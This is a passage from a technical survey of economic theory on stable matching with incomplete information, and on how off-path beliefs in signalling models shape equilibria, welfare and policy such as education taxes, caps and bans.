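where β⁰ is the prior and the sum runs over every profile s in both M⁻¹(z) and D. Beliefs that follow these rules are *Bayesian consistent*. If the two sets have no profile in common, the formula divides by zero and the firm can believe anything. This freedom is harmless, because no worker who could be in the market wants that offer.

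The modeller therefore has no off-path belief left to choose that would affect the result, unlike in the education game. In that game, a student who takes an unexpected amount of education has to guess what employers will pay for it, so her willingness to take it depends on her expectations. But a worker considering a block knows what she will be paid, so a firm can work out which types would agree.

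In the running example with λ = 0.4, but without education and with two identical firms, suppose firm 1 employs the worker at the same wage w whichever type she is. If firm 2 offers slightly more, both types accept, so firm 2 keeps its prior belief and expects her to produce 1.4. It therefore blocks unless w is already 1.4. Liu also considers a pessimistic version, where the firm puts all the weight on the least profitable of the types that would accept. Firm 2 then never offers more than 1, so every wage from 1 to 1.4 is stable, and the worker's employer can keep up to 0.4 of what she is expected to produce. In the optimistic version, firm 2 would pay up to 2, and no common wage is stable because firm 1 can't afford to match that.

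Liu proves that a stable matching with Bayesian-consistent beliefs always exists. Grossman and Perry's test for signalling games, which also bases beliefs on the types that would gain, sometimes eliminates every equilibrium. Liu can avoid this by assigning to each type profile a matching that would be stable if everyone knew the types. A firm then can't gain from any remaining type of worker who would accept its offer, so it can't gain on average over those types.

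Some matchings that pass Liu's test are hard to explain as the result of a real market. In the two-firm example, one such matching pays the low type 1 and the high type 2. Firms that see the wage can infer the worker's type, so no pair blocks. But the definition doesn't explain how her employer learned her type, and a low type would have wanted to claim to be a high one. Liu offers an optional condition that rules this out by requiring types who value every job equally to get the same matching and payment. In his survey, he also acknowledges a more general conflict between stability and giving workers a reason to reveal their types.

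Bayesian-consistent beliefs do not guarantee efficiency either. In another of Liu's examples, a firm employs a worker who produces 1 at no cost and receives no wage. It could instead hire a worker who is equally likely to be a good type, who produces 5 at a cost to herself of 1, or a bad type, who loses the firm 2 but gets enjoyment worth 1 from the job. Hiring her would create an expected surplus of 1.5, compared with 1 from the current worker. But the good type needs a wage of at least 1, and the bad type would accept that wage too, so the firm expects at most 0.5 from hiring her. It therefore keeps its current worker, who gives it 1. The firm correctly estimates who would accept, so the inefficiency is not due to undue pessimism.

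When both sides are uncertain, consistency can allow mutual distrust. Suppose a worker and a firm are each equally likely to be cooperative or not. If both are cooperative, each gets 1 from working together, and otherwise each gets −2. A cooperative worker who keeps to the prior expects −0.5 and refuses the match, and so does a cooperative firm. Since neither would agree to the match, neither can infer anything from the other's agreement.

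Liu argues that such a pair could persuade each other to match. The worker could say that she is cooperative, and that a cooperative firm should believe her because only a cooperative worker would gain from joining it. The firm could make the same argument about itself. Liu's *strong consistency* condition rules out the matching in which these two stay apart. With uncertainty on only one side, the extra condition makes no difference.

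### When the prior overrides the evidence

Firms could judge potential partners by the prior instead of the worst belief. Sushil Bikhchandani introduced a restriction of this kind into the theory of stable matching in 2017. As Wang describes it, a firm knows its own worker's type and assesses any other worker using only the prior and that worker's willingness to move.

Wang compares the approaches in a market with one firm and two workers. The first worker produces 5 at a cost of 2, and everyone knows this. The second is equally likely to be a low type, who produces 3 at a cost of 1, or a high type, who produces 10 at a cost of 3. If the firm employs the first worker, it has to pay her at least 2, so it nets at most 3. At a wage of 3.25, either type of the second worker would join, and under the prior the firm expects 6.5 − 3.25 = 3.25 from her. The firm and the second worker therefore block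 the match with the first worker, whichever type the second worker is.

Under rationalizable stability, the firm can keep the first worker at any wage from 2 to 3. It has no reason to switch if it thinks the second worker is a low type with probability above 5/7. It may have learned something since forming its prior, perhaps from an interview or the matching itself.

If the second worker is the low type, this market has no stable outcome under Bikhchandani's restriction. The firm leaves the first worker for the second, as just described. Once it employs her, it sees that she is a low type, from whom it can net at most 2, whereas rehiring the first worker at 2.5 would net it 2.5. But if it does so, the second worker looks like an average applicant again, and the firm would switch back to her. Leaving the job vacant isn't stable either, because the firm and the first worker would block it.

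Max Alston showed in 2020 that stable outcomes often fail to exist under this restriction, and Wang describes the problem as generic, meaning it doesn't depend on a special choice of payoffs. Liu and colleagues' existence proof relies on the rule that a firm must gain under every remaining possibility, including the truth. If the firm uses the prior instead, a pair can block even though the firm would lose from the worker's actual type. Liu thinks nobody should impose a belief from outside while the rounds are still running, because the rounds are meant to establish what firms can reasonably believe.

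### Why nobody makes an offer

The rounds of exclusion describe an analyst's reasoning. Pomatto asks whether the people in the market would reach the same conclusions if they had to make and answer offers. In his game, each worker can offer to join another firm at a stated wage, and firms then accept or refuse. If nobody makes an offer, the existing matching stays in place.

Everyone starts out expecting no offers. A firm that receives one interprets it by assuming as much rationality as the offer allows, as forward induction does in signalling games. A matching is stable if making no offer is a reasonable choice for every worker. Pomatto proves that this gives exactly the stable outcomes of Liu and colleagues, although the firms here maximise expected profit under ordinary beliefs. This supports Liu's claim that the definition doesn't need pessimistic firms.

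An example shows why the result isn't obvious. Before payments, a matched worker and firm each get the product of their types. Firm A is type 2 and employs a type-1 worker with no payment, so it gets 2. Another worker pays 4 to work for firm B, which is type 4. Firm B knows whether this worker is type 1 or type 2, but firm A doesn't. After the payment, she gets 0 if she is type 1 and 4 if she is type 2.

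If she were type 1, she could offer to pay firm A 0.5. She would net 1.5 and firm A would net at least 2.5, so firm A would accept regardless of its beliefs about her type. The first round therefore rules out type 1. In the second round, she can ask firm A for a wage of 1, because firm A now believes she is type 2 and expects 3 from her.

In an actual negotiation, however, a type-1 worker might also ask for the wage of 1, hoping to pass for type 2. Firm A would get only 1 from her, so it needs another reason to trust the offer. Pomatto derives one from firm B's beliefs. Firm B knew her type and expected her to stay. If she were type 1, firm B would have realised that she could make a modest offer that firm A was sure to accept, so it couldn't have expected her to stay. If she were type 2, firm B could have expected her to stay for fear of being mistaken for type 1. The offer is therefore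 easier to explain if she is type 2, and firm A accepts. This argument takes five steps of reasoning, compared with two rounds of exclusion.

Pomatto requires only that making no offer be *one* of a worker's reasonable choices. If it had to be the only reasonable choice, some markets would have no stable outcome. Similarly, few signalling equilibria remain when they have to hold under every off-path belief.

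Wang gives a different foundation that doesn't use a game of offers. He shows that rationalizable stability gives exactly the outcomes that Liu's matching functions can produce when firms may have extra private information and needn't share a prior. An analyst who accepts Liu's approach but doesn't know what else firms have observed should therefore use Wang's larger set of outcomes.

### Finding out before leaving

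A firm that fears hiring a low type could try to learn more first. In 2020, Yi-Chun Chen and Gaoji Hu proposed a process in which pairs form at random and firms learn from new partners, from other people's moves and from pairs that don't move. According to Liu's survey, a pair rematches only if the firm would gain in every case it still considers possible, and the process ends in an outcome that is stable in a sense close to that of Liu and colleagues. Chen and Hu later extended the theory to uncertainty on both sides, using worst-case individual rationality.

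Emiliya Lazarova and Dinko Dimitrov made the opposite, optimistic assumption in 2017. In their model, a pair rematches if both would gain in at least one possible case, and the partners then see each other's types. Under certain conditions, this process ends in a matching that would be stable if everyone had known the types from the start. In the earlier case where total surplus was 15 instead of 16, an optimistic firm would hire the type-3 worker and discover how good she was.

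*Information-Credible Stability in Matching with Incomplete Information* (Mishra, 2025) lets a worker and a firm run a test, such as an interview, before they commit to each other. The test reveals their types with a given accuracy at a given cost. Suppose they net 5 in total from their current matches, and together they would produce 8 with probability 0.2 and 4 otherwise. Their expected output together is 4.8, so they wouldn't leave their partners without a test. With a perfect test, they could leave only if the result was 8. This option is worth 0.2 × (8 − 5) = 0.6, so they block if the test costs less than that.

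Pairs can always skip the test, so this stability concept can only remove outcomes from the set that is stable without testing. Mishra calls the outcomes it removes "fear-driven" and attributes this kind of stability to Liu and colleagues, the interpretation Liu warns against. Mishra's benchmark also differs from theirs because it assesses blocks by expected surplus before anyone knows any types. In their model, workers know their own types and firms know their employees' types.

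Mishra concludes that a stable allocation always exists, and that with a free and perfect test, stability is the same as under complete information. Both conclusions depend on how one measures what a pair gives up by leaving their current partners. Suppose there are two firms and two workers, and two high types produce 8 together while any other pair produces less. Before anyone knows the types, each matched pair expects less than 8, so all four together expect less than 16. If they swapped partners, at least one of the new pairs would consist of a firm and a worker who currently expect less than 8 in total. That pair would take the free test in case both were high types, so no allocation would be stable. To avoid this, one has to compare the test result with what the pair would earn in their current matches *given their actual types*, as Mishra does in the proof for perfect tests but not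 in the definition.

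## What happens when signals are sent before partners match?

In the matching models so far, a worker could influence a firm's opinion of her only through her willingness to change partners. Suppose she can also acquire education before firms choose. In Spence's game, all employers are alike, and education raises her wage. If firms differ in quality, it can also help her match with a better one. Good firms are scarce, so what firms believe about one worker also affects which firms other workers match with.

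### A two-sided example

Let workers and firms each be of type 1 (low) or type 2 (high), with a share λ of high types on both sides. Everyone can see a firm's type, but only the worker knows her own. A worker and firm who match produce the product of their types and split it equally, with no other payment. Education m costs a worker m divided by her type. Before that cost, each partner gets:

| | Low firm | High firm |
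|---|---|---|
| Low worker | 0.5 | 1 |
| High worker | 1 | 2 |

In a separating equilibrium, high workers take m units and high firms hire them. A low worker gets 0.5 and would net 1 − m by copying the high workers, so m must be at least 0.5. At exactly 0.5, a high worker nets 2 − 0.25 = 1.75. The worst belief also supports larger signals, up to 2 units, because a high worker with no education would match with a low firm and get 1.

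Suppose no worker takes any education. Firms can't tell workers apart, so they match at random. A high worker then expects 1 + λ and a low worker half that. If one worker takes a little education and firms hold the worst belief, every firm would rather have somebody from the pool. The deviator couldn't keep a high firm, because it would leave her for a worker now at a low firm, who would be willing to move. She therefore ends up at a low firm, where even a high worker gets at most 1, so pooling remains an equilibrium.

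Small differences in belief matter more here than in the education game, where the wage rises smoothly with the employer's belief. The deviator gets a low firm if firms think her slightly less likely than average to be a high type, and is certain to get a high firm if they think her slightly more likely. With λ = 0.4, the pool in the education game survived any belief up to 0.8 that a worker with 0.8 units was a high type. In the matching market, it fails once that belief exceeds 0.4. At exactly 0.4, the passive belief, firms are indifferent between the deviator and the others, so the pool survives if they keep choosing at random.

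The same belief also changes the prospects of workers who don't deviate. Suppose there are ten workers and ten firms, and four of the firms are high. When all the workers pool, each has a 40% chance of matching with a high firm. If one worker deviates and firms take her for a low type, the other nine share the four high firms and their chances rise to 44%. If firms take her for a high type, she matches with a high firm, which leaves three for the other nine and lowers their chances to 33%.

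The intuitive criterion rejects the pool. A low worker who passed for a high one would net 1 − m, which is less than the (1 + λ)/2 she gets in the pool when m is above (1 − λ)/2. A high worker gains from being recognised when 2 − m/2 exceeds 1 + λ, so m must be below 2(1 − λ). Any signal between these limits breaks the pool. With λ = 0.4, the limits are 0.3 and 1.2 units, compared with 0.6 and 1.2 in the education game. The lower limit is smaller because a low worker gains only 0.5 from matching with a high firm instead of a low one.

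A high worker gains twice as much from a better firm as a low worker does, so unlike in Spence's model, the types could separate even if education cost them the same. If m units cost everyone m, half a unit would still deter low workers, and high workers would net 1.5 instead of the 1 they would get from a low firm. *The Theory of Assortative Matching Based on Costly Signals* (Hoppe, Moldovanu and Sela, 2009) relies entirely on this difference in gains, because its signals cost every type the same.

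### What sorting is worth

In Spence's game, separation only wastes resources. Education doesn't make workers more productive in the two-sided example either, but it sorts them across firms, which raises total output. A high worker at a low firm and a low worker at a high firm produce 2 each, or 4 in total. If they swap jobs, the high pair produces 4 and the low pair produces 1, or 5 in total.

With the cheapest separation, total output minus the cost of education is

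4λ + (1 − λ) − 0.25λ = 1 + 2.75λ.

With pooling at zero it is (1 + λ)². The difference is λ(0.75 − λ), so separation is better when λ is below 0.75.

| Share of high types | Separation | Pooling at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.10 | 1.96 |
| 0.6 | 2.65 | 2.56 |
| 0.9 | 3.475 | 3.61 |

Sorting adds λ(1 − λ) to output. This gain is small when nearly everyone is a high type, but the cost of signalling grows with the number of high-type workers.

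High firms always prefer separation, which gives them 2 instead of 1 + λ, while low firms and low workers always prefer the pool. High workers prefer separation when λ is below 0.75. Total surplus has the same threshold, because high firms gain exactly as much from separation as low firms and low workers together lose. Workers as a group lose from separation once λ exceeds 0.5. Between 0.5 and 0.75, signalling therefore raises total surplus at the workers' expense, since firms share the benefit of sorting but bear none of the signalling cost.

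The intuitive criterion selects separation for every value of λ. When λ is above 0.75, separation yields less surplus than pooling, as in Stiglitz's example, but here high firms would object to pooling.

Hoppe and colleagues make the same comparison with many types and signals from both sides of the market. They describe men and women who each get the product of the two partners' types. Suppose there is a continuum of each, with the same distribution of types X. Under sorting, type x matches with type x and gets x². Moving up to a slightly better partner is worth x for each unit of the partner's quality, so the signal has to grow at rate x, which makes it x²/2. Signals therefore use up exactly half of output. The average person nets E[X²]/2, compared with (E[X])² under random matching, so sorting is better when

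E[X²] ≥ 2(E[X])².

This holds when the standard deviation is at least as large as the mean. If only one side has to signal, a standard deviation of about 0.58 times the mean is enough. A uniform distribution starting from zero has exactly this ratio.

Hoppe and colleagues warn against applying the continuum result to small markets. In one of their examples, where the standard deviation is 0.95 times the mean, random matching is better with ten or more pairs, but signalling is better with fewer. They also show that men may all keep signalling even though every man would prefer random matching, because no man gains by being the only one to stop. This happens if there are equal numbers of men and women, and men's types are distributed more towards the top than a uniform distribution on the same range.

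In this model, pooling at zero doesn't need a harsh off-path belief, because types are hidden on both sides. A man who signals alone ranks first among the men, but no woman has signalled, so he still draws his partner at random. In the example with workers and firms, by contrast, everybody knows which firms are good, so a worker can gain if firms think well of her signal.

### Adding wages

With a fixed split, a firm can only accept or reject a worker. Han, Sam and Shin (2021), in *Designing a Competitive Monotone Signaling Equilibrium*, also let firms choose a reaction, such as a wage. Their model has a continuum of workers and a continuum of firms. A *competitive signalling equilibrium* specifies each worker's signal, the firms' common belief after each signal, a *market reaction function* and a *matching function*. The market reaction function gives the wage for each signal that workers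 use, and the matching function gives the firms that hire workers with that signal.

Each worker takes the wages as given and chooses her best signal, and each firm chooses the signal it wants its worker to have. The number of workers with each signal must equal the number of firms that want that signal, and no worker-firm pair can block the matching at another feasible wage.

The market reaction function doesn't cover unused signals, so the definition needs a separate condition for when a worker would deviate to one. She deviates if there is a firm and a feasible wage at which both she and the firm would be better off. The firm judges her by its off-path belief and compares her with the worker it would otherwise employ.

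The two-type example shows what this means when wages replace the equal split. Suppose nobody takes education and every worker earns w. A firm of type x then expects a profit of x(1 + λ) − w. If firms are certain that a deviator is low, a firm of type x would produce x with her, so it would pay her less than w − λx. Her best offer comes from a low firm and is just under w − λ. If firms are certain that she is high, her best offer comes from a high firm and is just under w + 2(1 − λ). With λ = 0.4, the worst belief leads to a pay cut of just over 0.4 at a low firm, while the favourable belief leads to a raise of almost 1.2 at a high firm. The belief affects who employs her as well as her pay, because a worker's type matters twice as much to a high firm as to a low one.

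### Monotone beliefs

In this market, D1 is equivalent to requiring that firms' beliefs be what Han and colleagues call *stronger monotone*. For any two signals, every type that firms consider possible after the larger signal must be at least as high as every type they consider possible after the smaller one. If firms thought the type of a worker with the smaller signal could be anywhere from 0 to 2, and that of a worker with the larger signal anywhere from 1 to 3, their beliefs would fail the condition, although the second range is higher overall.

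The equivalence requires single crossing, and it requires workers to like higher wages and dislike larger signals. With a continuum of types, it leaves exactly one belief after each unused signal:

- below the smallest signal in use, the worker is certainly the lowest type;
- above the largest signal in use, she is certainly the highest type;
- in a gap where the equilibrium signal jumps at some type z, she is certainly type z.

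D1 therefore requires the worst belief only at the bottom. In a gap, type z is indifferent between the signals at the two ends. Higher types prefer the upper end and lower types the lower end, so type z needs the smallest reward to choose a signal in between. To check whether a signal would upset the equilibrium, it is enough to check whether the type that firms would infer from it gains by sending it, because if that type doesn't gain, no other type does.

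When worker quality is also worth more to better firms, and some related conditions hold, better firms hire the workers with larger signals. Signals, wages, beliefs and matches then rise together in every equilibrium that passes D1.

Cho and Sobel had used a weaker property, that firms never attribute a larger signal to a type lower than one who sends a smaller signal. This is enough to break up pools when firms can pay any wage. But it doesn't determine beliefs about signals inside a gap, and gaps matter when wages have a limit.

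### Why a cap creates a pool at the top

Under D1, the best worker in a pool can usually break it up by taking slightly more education. No firm can reward her for this if the pool's wage is already at the legal maximum, so pools can survive only at that wage. They must also include the highest types, because a better worker outside the pool would take more education, which would be worthwhile only at a wage above the legal maximum.

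Han and colleagues prove that each interval of feasible wages has exactly one D1 equilibrium, provided that both sides value money one for one and some technical conditions hold. A wage cap at or above the top wage under full separation changes nothing. With a lower cap, types below some threshold signal as they would without it, and everyone above the threshold sends the same signal and earns the cap. If only one wage is allowed, everyone who enters the market pools. A minimum wage above zero keeps the lowest types on both sides out of the market.

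The worker at the threshold must be indifferent between her own signal and wage and those of the pool. The firm that would employ her must be indifferent between hiring her at her own wage and paying the cap for a random member of the pool. The average member of the pool is better than she is, so the firm will pay noticeably more for one, and the wage jumps at the threshold. The signal must jump too, or workers just below the threshold would join the pool.

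The jump leaves a gap of unused signals, and D1 requires firms to attribute them to the threshold type. If a worker in the pool chose less education and landed in this gap, firms would therefore take them for the weakest member of the pool, not the weakest worker in the market. This less pessimistic belief is enough to stop workers from leaving the pool.

In one of their examples, output is the product of the worker's type, the firm's type and the signal, so the signal is productive. It costs its square divided by the worker's type. Workers' types are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and firms' types from 0 to 2, and the minimum wage is 0.1, which keeps the bottom 48% of both sides out. Without a cap, the best worker chooses a signal of 1.33 and earns about 2.14. With a cap of about 1.61, everyone above type 0.90 chooses a signal of 1.12, and nobody chooses a signal between 0.98 and 1.12. (The paper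 prints a cap of 2.5, but that is above the highest wage anyone earns without a cap. The threshold and signal it reports fit a cap of 1.61.)

A cap on signals saves signalling costs among the best workers but gives up the sorting within that group. Han and colleagues find numerically that, in a wide range of cases, the best policy is to let most workers separate and to pool those at the top. The gain is largest when the mean and variance of firms' types are small and signals add nothing to output. When firms are identical, as in Spence's model, sorting has no value, so full separation is never the planner's best policy.

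### Signalling for rank

Hopkins (2012), in *Job Market Signaling of Relative Position, or Becker Married to Spence*, studies a similar market but doesn't use D1 to select an equilibrium. He notes that the worst belief can support pooling here too, but he concentrates on separation.

Under separation, a worker gets the firm that has the same rank among firms as she has among workers. If G is the distribution of workers' types and H that of firms' types, a worker of type z gets a firm of quality

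S(z) = H⁻¹(G(z)).

Her signal x(z) then depends on how wages are set. If wages are fixed and a job is worth the firm's quality to her, the marginal cost of the signal times x′(z) must equal S′(z), which measures how much better the next firm up is. If wages are flexible and output is the product of the two types, it must instead equal S(z), because a better firm makes her ability more productive.

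In either case, how much she signals depends on the other workers and on the available jobs. Separating equilibria in Spence's model don't have this dependence, and it doesn't show in the two-type example because both sides have the same share of high types. Hopkins points out that his model reduces to the classic one when the two distributions are identical.

Off-path beliefs matter again when there are more workers than jobs. With fixed wages, even the worst job may be much better than unemployment, so the marginal worker who gets one must take noticeably more education than those who don't, leaving a gap of education levels that no one chooses. Hopkins supports the equilibrium by assuming that firms believe anyone who chooses a level in this gap belongs among the unemployed. Under D1, firms would attribute these signals to the marginal worker, which also supports the equilibrium, since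 the worst firm already employs someone of her type and has no reason to switch. With flexible wages there is no gap, because the worst firm pays its worker no more than she would get if unemployed.

### When firms have their own information

The uniqueness result of Han and colleagues applies to firms that learn about a worker only from her signal. Employers also interview people and check references, and some are better at it than others. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2020) adds these differences in firms' information to Spence's model with two types of worker. Each firm can hire one worker, and each combination of an education requirement and a wage is a separate market. In an unused market, firms may expect only workers who would be willing to apply there, a restriction close to D1. If firms have no information of their own, the only equilibrium is the least-cost separating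 outcome.

If firms never reject a high type but some fail to spot low types, there can be several equilibria. Take the running example with λ = 0.4 and about 1.48 firms per worker. Let the firms' expertise be spread evenly, from those that spot no low types to those that spot them all. The conditions that Kurlat and Scheuer derive then give two equilibria:

- High types take one unit of education, earn 2 and net 1.5, while low types earn 1. Firms break even and their expertise is useless, because no high types are left among the uneducated.
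- Nobody takes education. Firms that can spot at least two-thirds of low types pay 5/3 to the workers they accept. All the high types get this wage, as do about 16% of the low types who slip through, and the other low types earn 1.

At the wage of 5/3, a firm that spots exactly two-thirds of low types chooses from a group with twice as many high types as low types, so it just breaks even, and more expert firms make a profit. The second equilibrium makes some people better off and nobody worse off.

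A different off-path belief wouldn't remove this multiplicity, because employers in the first equilibrium are right to think that uneducated workers are low types. When more high types skip education, more firms find it worthwhile to search among the uneducated, which encourages more high types to skip it. Kurlat and Scheuer show that full signalling is always one of the equilibria. In other examples there are equilibria in which only some high types signal, and everyone is at least as well off in those with less signalling. But an equilibrium with no signalling can leave the most expert firms worse off than partial signalling does, because they have to pay more for workers they could already identify.

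Expertise also removes an oddity of Spence's model, in which even a few low types make every high type signal. When firms are expert and low types are rare enough, an equilibrium without signalling always exists, and its wage approaches the high type's productivity as the share of low types falls to zero.

The kind of mistake firms make also matters. If firms never accept a low type by mistake but some fail to recognise high types, the equilibrium is essentially unique. High types whom most firms can recognise take no education, while those who are hardest to recognise may have to signal.

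## How does the choice of belief change comparative statics and welfare?

Economists often build signalling models to do comparative statics, which means seeing how the outcome responds to a change such as a more able workforce or a tax on education. In the running example, even the direction of the response can depend on which equilibrium the modeller follows, and that choice depends on off-path beliefs.

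We can compare four ways of selecting an equilibrium:

- least-cost separation, which the intuitive criterion and D1 select;
- pooling at zero, which the passive belief implies;
- costliest pooling, where both types take λ units, which requires the worst belief;
- the high type's favourite, meaning least-cost separation or pooling at zero, whichever she prefers. Undefeated equilibrium and persuasiveness both lead to this rule here.

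Employers break even, so surplus per worker is the average wage, 1 + λ, minus the average cost of education. Under separation, education costs λ/2 per worker on average, so surplus is 1 + λ/2. Pooling at zero education costs nothing, so surplus is 1 + λ. In the costliest pooling equilibrium, education costs a high type λ/2 and a low type λ, so surplus is 1 + λ²/2. Each cell in the table gives average education and then surplus.

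| λ | Least-cost separation | Pooling at zero | Costliest pooling | High type's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2; 1.10 | 0; 1.20 | 0.2; 1.02 | 0.2; 1.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.4; 1.20 | 0; 1.40 | 0.4; 1.08 | 0.4; 1.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.6; 1.30 | 0; 1.60 | 0.6; 1.18 | 0; 1.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.8; 1.40 | 0; 1.80 | 0.8; 1.32 | 0; 1.80 |
| 0.99 | 0.99; 1.50 | 0; 1.99 | 0.99; 1.49 | 0; 1.99 |
| 1 | 0; 2.00 | 0; 2.00 | 0; 2.00 | 0; 2.00 |

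### More high types

Suppose a researcher finds that average education is higher in regions with a larger share of able workers. Least-cost separation and costliest pooling both predict this, and they predict the same average. To tell them apart, she would have to look at whether education varies within a region, since under pooling everyone in the region has the same amount.

Under the high type's favourite equilibrium, average education rises with λ to 0.5, then drops to zero as λ passes one half. The high type's payoff is 1.5 just before and just after the drop, but the low type's rises from 1 to 1.5, so surplus rises from 1.25 to 1.5.

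Without a further selection rule, the worst belief permits any surplus from 1 to 1 + λ. At the bottom of this range, the high type takes two units and nets 1, the same as the low type. If λ rises from 0.4 to 0.8, surplus could therefore rise by as much as 0.8 or fall by as much as 0.4.

In the last two rows, surplus under separation jumps from about 1.5 to 2 when the last low type disappears, because separation lowers each high type's payoff by 0.5 however rare low types are. Surplus approaches 2 smoothly under pooling at zero and under the high type's favourite.

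In *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, Frankel and Kartik (2026) describe the same jump in a model with a continuum of types. They define the *waste ratio* as what a type spends on signalling divided by what she would gain from being recognised at no cost. In the running example, the high type spends 0.5 and would gain 1, so the ratio is one half. In their separating equilibrium, the ratio doesn't depend on how common each type is, as long as every type is possible, but it drops to zero under complete information.

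### A wider productivity gap

Suppose the high type's productivity is 1 + g, so that m units of education cost her m/(1 + g). The low type won't copy her if m is at least g, so least-cost separation requires g units. The high type then nets 1 + g − g/(1 + g), compared with 1 + λg if both types pool at zero education. She prefers pooling once λ reaches g/(1 + g).

Under least-cost separation, the high type's education rises in step with the productivity gap g. In the high type's favourite equilibrium, it stays at zero until g is large enough and then jumps. With λ = 0.6, it jumps from 0 to 1.5 units at g = 1.5. The jump reduces surplus from 1.90 to 1.54, so a slight increase in the high type's productivity at that point makes the market as a whole worse off.

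### Harder signals and cheaper ones

Frankel and Kartik show that under separation, making a signal such as an exam harder for everyone in the same proportion does not reduce the cost of signalling. If education becomes twice as costly for both types, half a unit is enough to deter the low type. The high type then takes half a unit instead of one, and its signalling cost stays at 0.5.

With two types, the waste ratio is the high type's cost per unit divided by the low type's, so it changes only if their *relative* costs change. With a continuum of types starting from zero, suppose the reward for being thought type θ is proportional to θ^β and the cost of a given signal is proportional to θ^(−σ). The waste ratio is then the same for every type:

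W = β / (β + σ).

Waste is high when rewards rise steeply with perceived type, and low when better types have a large cost advantage. Frankel and Kartik conclude that making an exam favour able students more would reduce waste, while making it uniformly harder or easier would not necessarily do so.

A cheaper signal can increase waste. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, models job applicants who can buy AI assistance with written applications. The assistance saves weaker applicants more effort per unit of work, which makes it easier for them to imitate stronger ones. In the running example, suppose a new tool cuts the cost of a unit of education from 1 to 0.6 for the low type and from 0.5 to 0.4 for the high type. Separation then takes 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 units and costs the high type 0.67 instead of 0.5. Vaccari finds that profitable assistance can lower welfare in this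 way even when employers still learn everyone's ability. If workers pooled at zero education, the tool would make no difference.

More competition also increases waste under separation. Suppose N people compete for one prize, which goes to whoever seems the best type. With types spread evenly from zero to one and signalling costs inversely proportional to type, Frankel and Kartik find a waste ratio of (N − 1)/N. Two competitors waste half of what they stand to gain, and ten waste 90%. If nobody signalled and they drew lots for the prize, there would be no waste for any N.

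### Taxing or banning education

Suppose the government taxes education at t per unit and divides the revenue equally among all workers. Copying the high type now costs the low type 1 + t per unit, so 1/(1 + t) units are enough to separate the types. The high type's real cost of education falls from 1/2 to 1/[2(1 + t)]. The tax payment is a transfer, not a loss.

With t = 1, education falls to half a unit, as it did when education became twice as hard, but the high type's real cost is 0.25 instead of 0.5. The table shows surplus under each policy for λ = 0.4.

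| Selection | No policy | Education twice as hard | Rebated tax of 1 | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least-cost separation | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.30 | 1.40 |
| Pooling at zero | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Costliest pooling | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.40 |
| High type's favourite | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.30 | 1.40 |
| Worst belief alone | 1.00 to 1.40 | 1.00 to 1.40 | 1.24 to 1.40 | 1.40 |

Under separation, the tax raises the low type's payoff by λt/(1 + t), which is her rebate. It changes the high type's payoff by (λ − 1/2)t/(1 + t), so she gains only if high types are a majority. As the tax grows, both payoffs approach 1 + λ, the payoff in the pool at zero, although employers can still tell the types apart.

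The rebate can also affect which equilibrium is selected. If the government kept the revenue, a tax of 1 would leave the high type with 1.25 under separation, compared with 1.4 under pooling. If the selection rule picks the high type's preferred equilibrium, the market would then switch to pooling, where no one gets education and the tax raises no revenue.

A ban on education moves everyone to the pool at zero education. If the ban replaces least-cost separation, surplus rises by λ/2, but the high type loses when λ is below one half. Both types gain if it replaces the costliest pool.

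A partial ban, which puts a ceiling on the signal, can be worse than no ban, because under D1 all workers pool at the ceiling when it is low. With λ = 0.4, surplus is 1.20 without a ceiling, 1.16 with a ceiling of 0.3 units and 1.08 with a ceiling of 0.4. Any ceiling between 0.25 units and one unit lowers surplus, and any ceiling below 0.25 raises it. If workers were already pooling at zero, a ceiling would have no effect.

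A complete ban does no harm in this example because employers have no productive use for the information it destroys. Frankel and Kartik add such a use by letting firms choose how much to invest in each worker, with investment worth more when the worker is better. Separation then beats pooling if

σ / (β + σ) > (E[θ])^β / E[θ^β].

The left side is the share of surplus that remains after signalling, and the right side is the share that firms can produce without knowing types. When β = 2 and σ = 1, separation is better only if the standard deviation of types is more than about 1.41 times their mean. When σ = 8, it only needs to exceed half the mean. A ban is therefore easiest to defend when workers are similar or when good workers have little cost advantage in signalling.

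### When schools design the signal

In the models so far, employers see education directly. In *Signaling Design* (Camboni, Niu and colleagues, 2025), profit-seeking schools decide what employers see. Each school sets a fee and a rule that turns a student's effort into a grade or certificate. Workers need schooling to get a job, but effort doesn't make them more productive.

If there is only one school, it gives every student the same certificate and charges a fee equal to their average productivity. With the running example's numbers and λ = 0.4, the fee is 1.4. Everyone enrols and makes no effort. Surplus is at its maximum, but the school takes all of it.

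This result depends on what employers believe about students who enrol unexpectedly. Suppose the school charges 1.39 and gives a certificate to anyone who exerts 0.01 units of effort. If employers took every certificate holder for a low type, they would pay 1 and nobody would enrol. With such beliefs, the school could be sure of filling its places only at a fee below 1.

Camboni and colleagues rule this out by applying an extended version of D1 after every possible choice of fees and grading rules, including those that no school makes in equilibrium. If nobody enrolled, a low type would switch to enrolling only for a wage above 1.40, and a high type only for a wage above 1.395. Employers must therefore believe that a certificate holder is a high type and pay her 2, which makes everyone want to enrol. The school can thus charge a fee as close to 1.4 as it likes.

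When two or more schools compete, there is always an equilibrium with no fees and least-cost separation. Surplus is then 1.2 instead of 1.4, but students now keep all of it. There are also equilibria in which some high types share a certificate with low types. These partial-pooling equilibria disappear if a change in one school's policy can affect students elsewhere only by changing the mix of types among them.

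Competing schools can't sustain a free, uninformative certificate, because one of them could attract high types by charging a small fee for a more informative one. At λ = 0.9, both types would prefer the uninformative certificate to separation, so the case against competition here relies on the kind of inference Stiglitz questioned.

The ranking can also change if fees have a ceiling and some students would harm employers. Suppose half the students would produce 2 and the other half would cost an employer 1. Without a ceiling, a single school charges 2, only good students enrol, and surplus is 1. With a ceiling of 1, half the bad students enrol too, and surplus falls to 0.75. Competing schools keep bad students out but make good ones spend effort. If effort costs good students half as much as bad ones, competition yields a surplus of 0.5. If it costs them a tenth as much, competition yields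 0.9, more than the single school's 0.75.

### When an informed seller names a price

Prices can also be signals. Suppose an asset is worth either 1 or 2 to a buyer and 80% of that to its owner, so trade is always worthwhile. Only the owner knows the asset's value, and 90% of assets are worth 2 to the buyer. The owner names a price, and the buyer accepts or refuses. If every asset were traded, the expected gain from trade would be 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.38.

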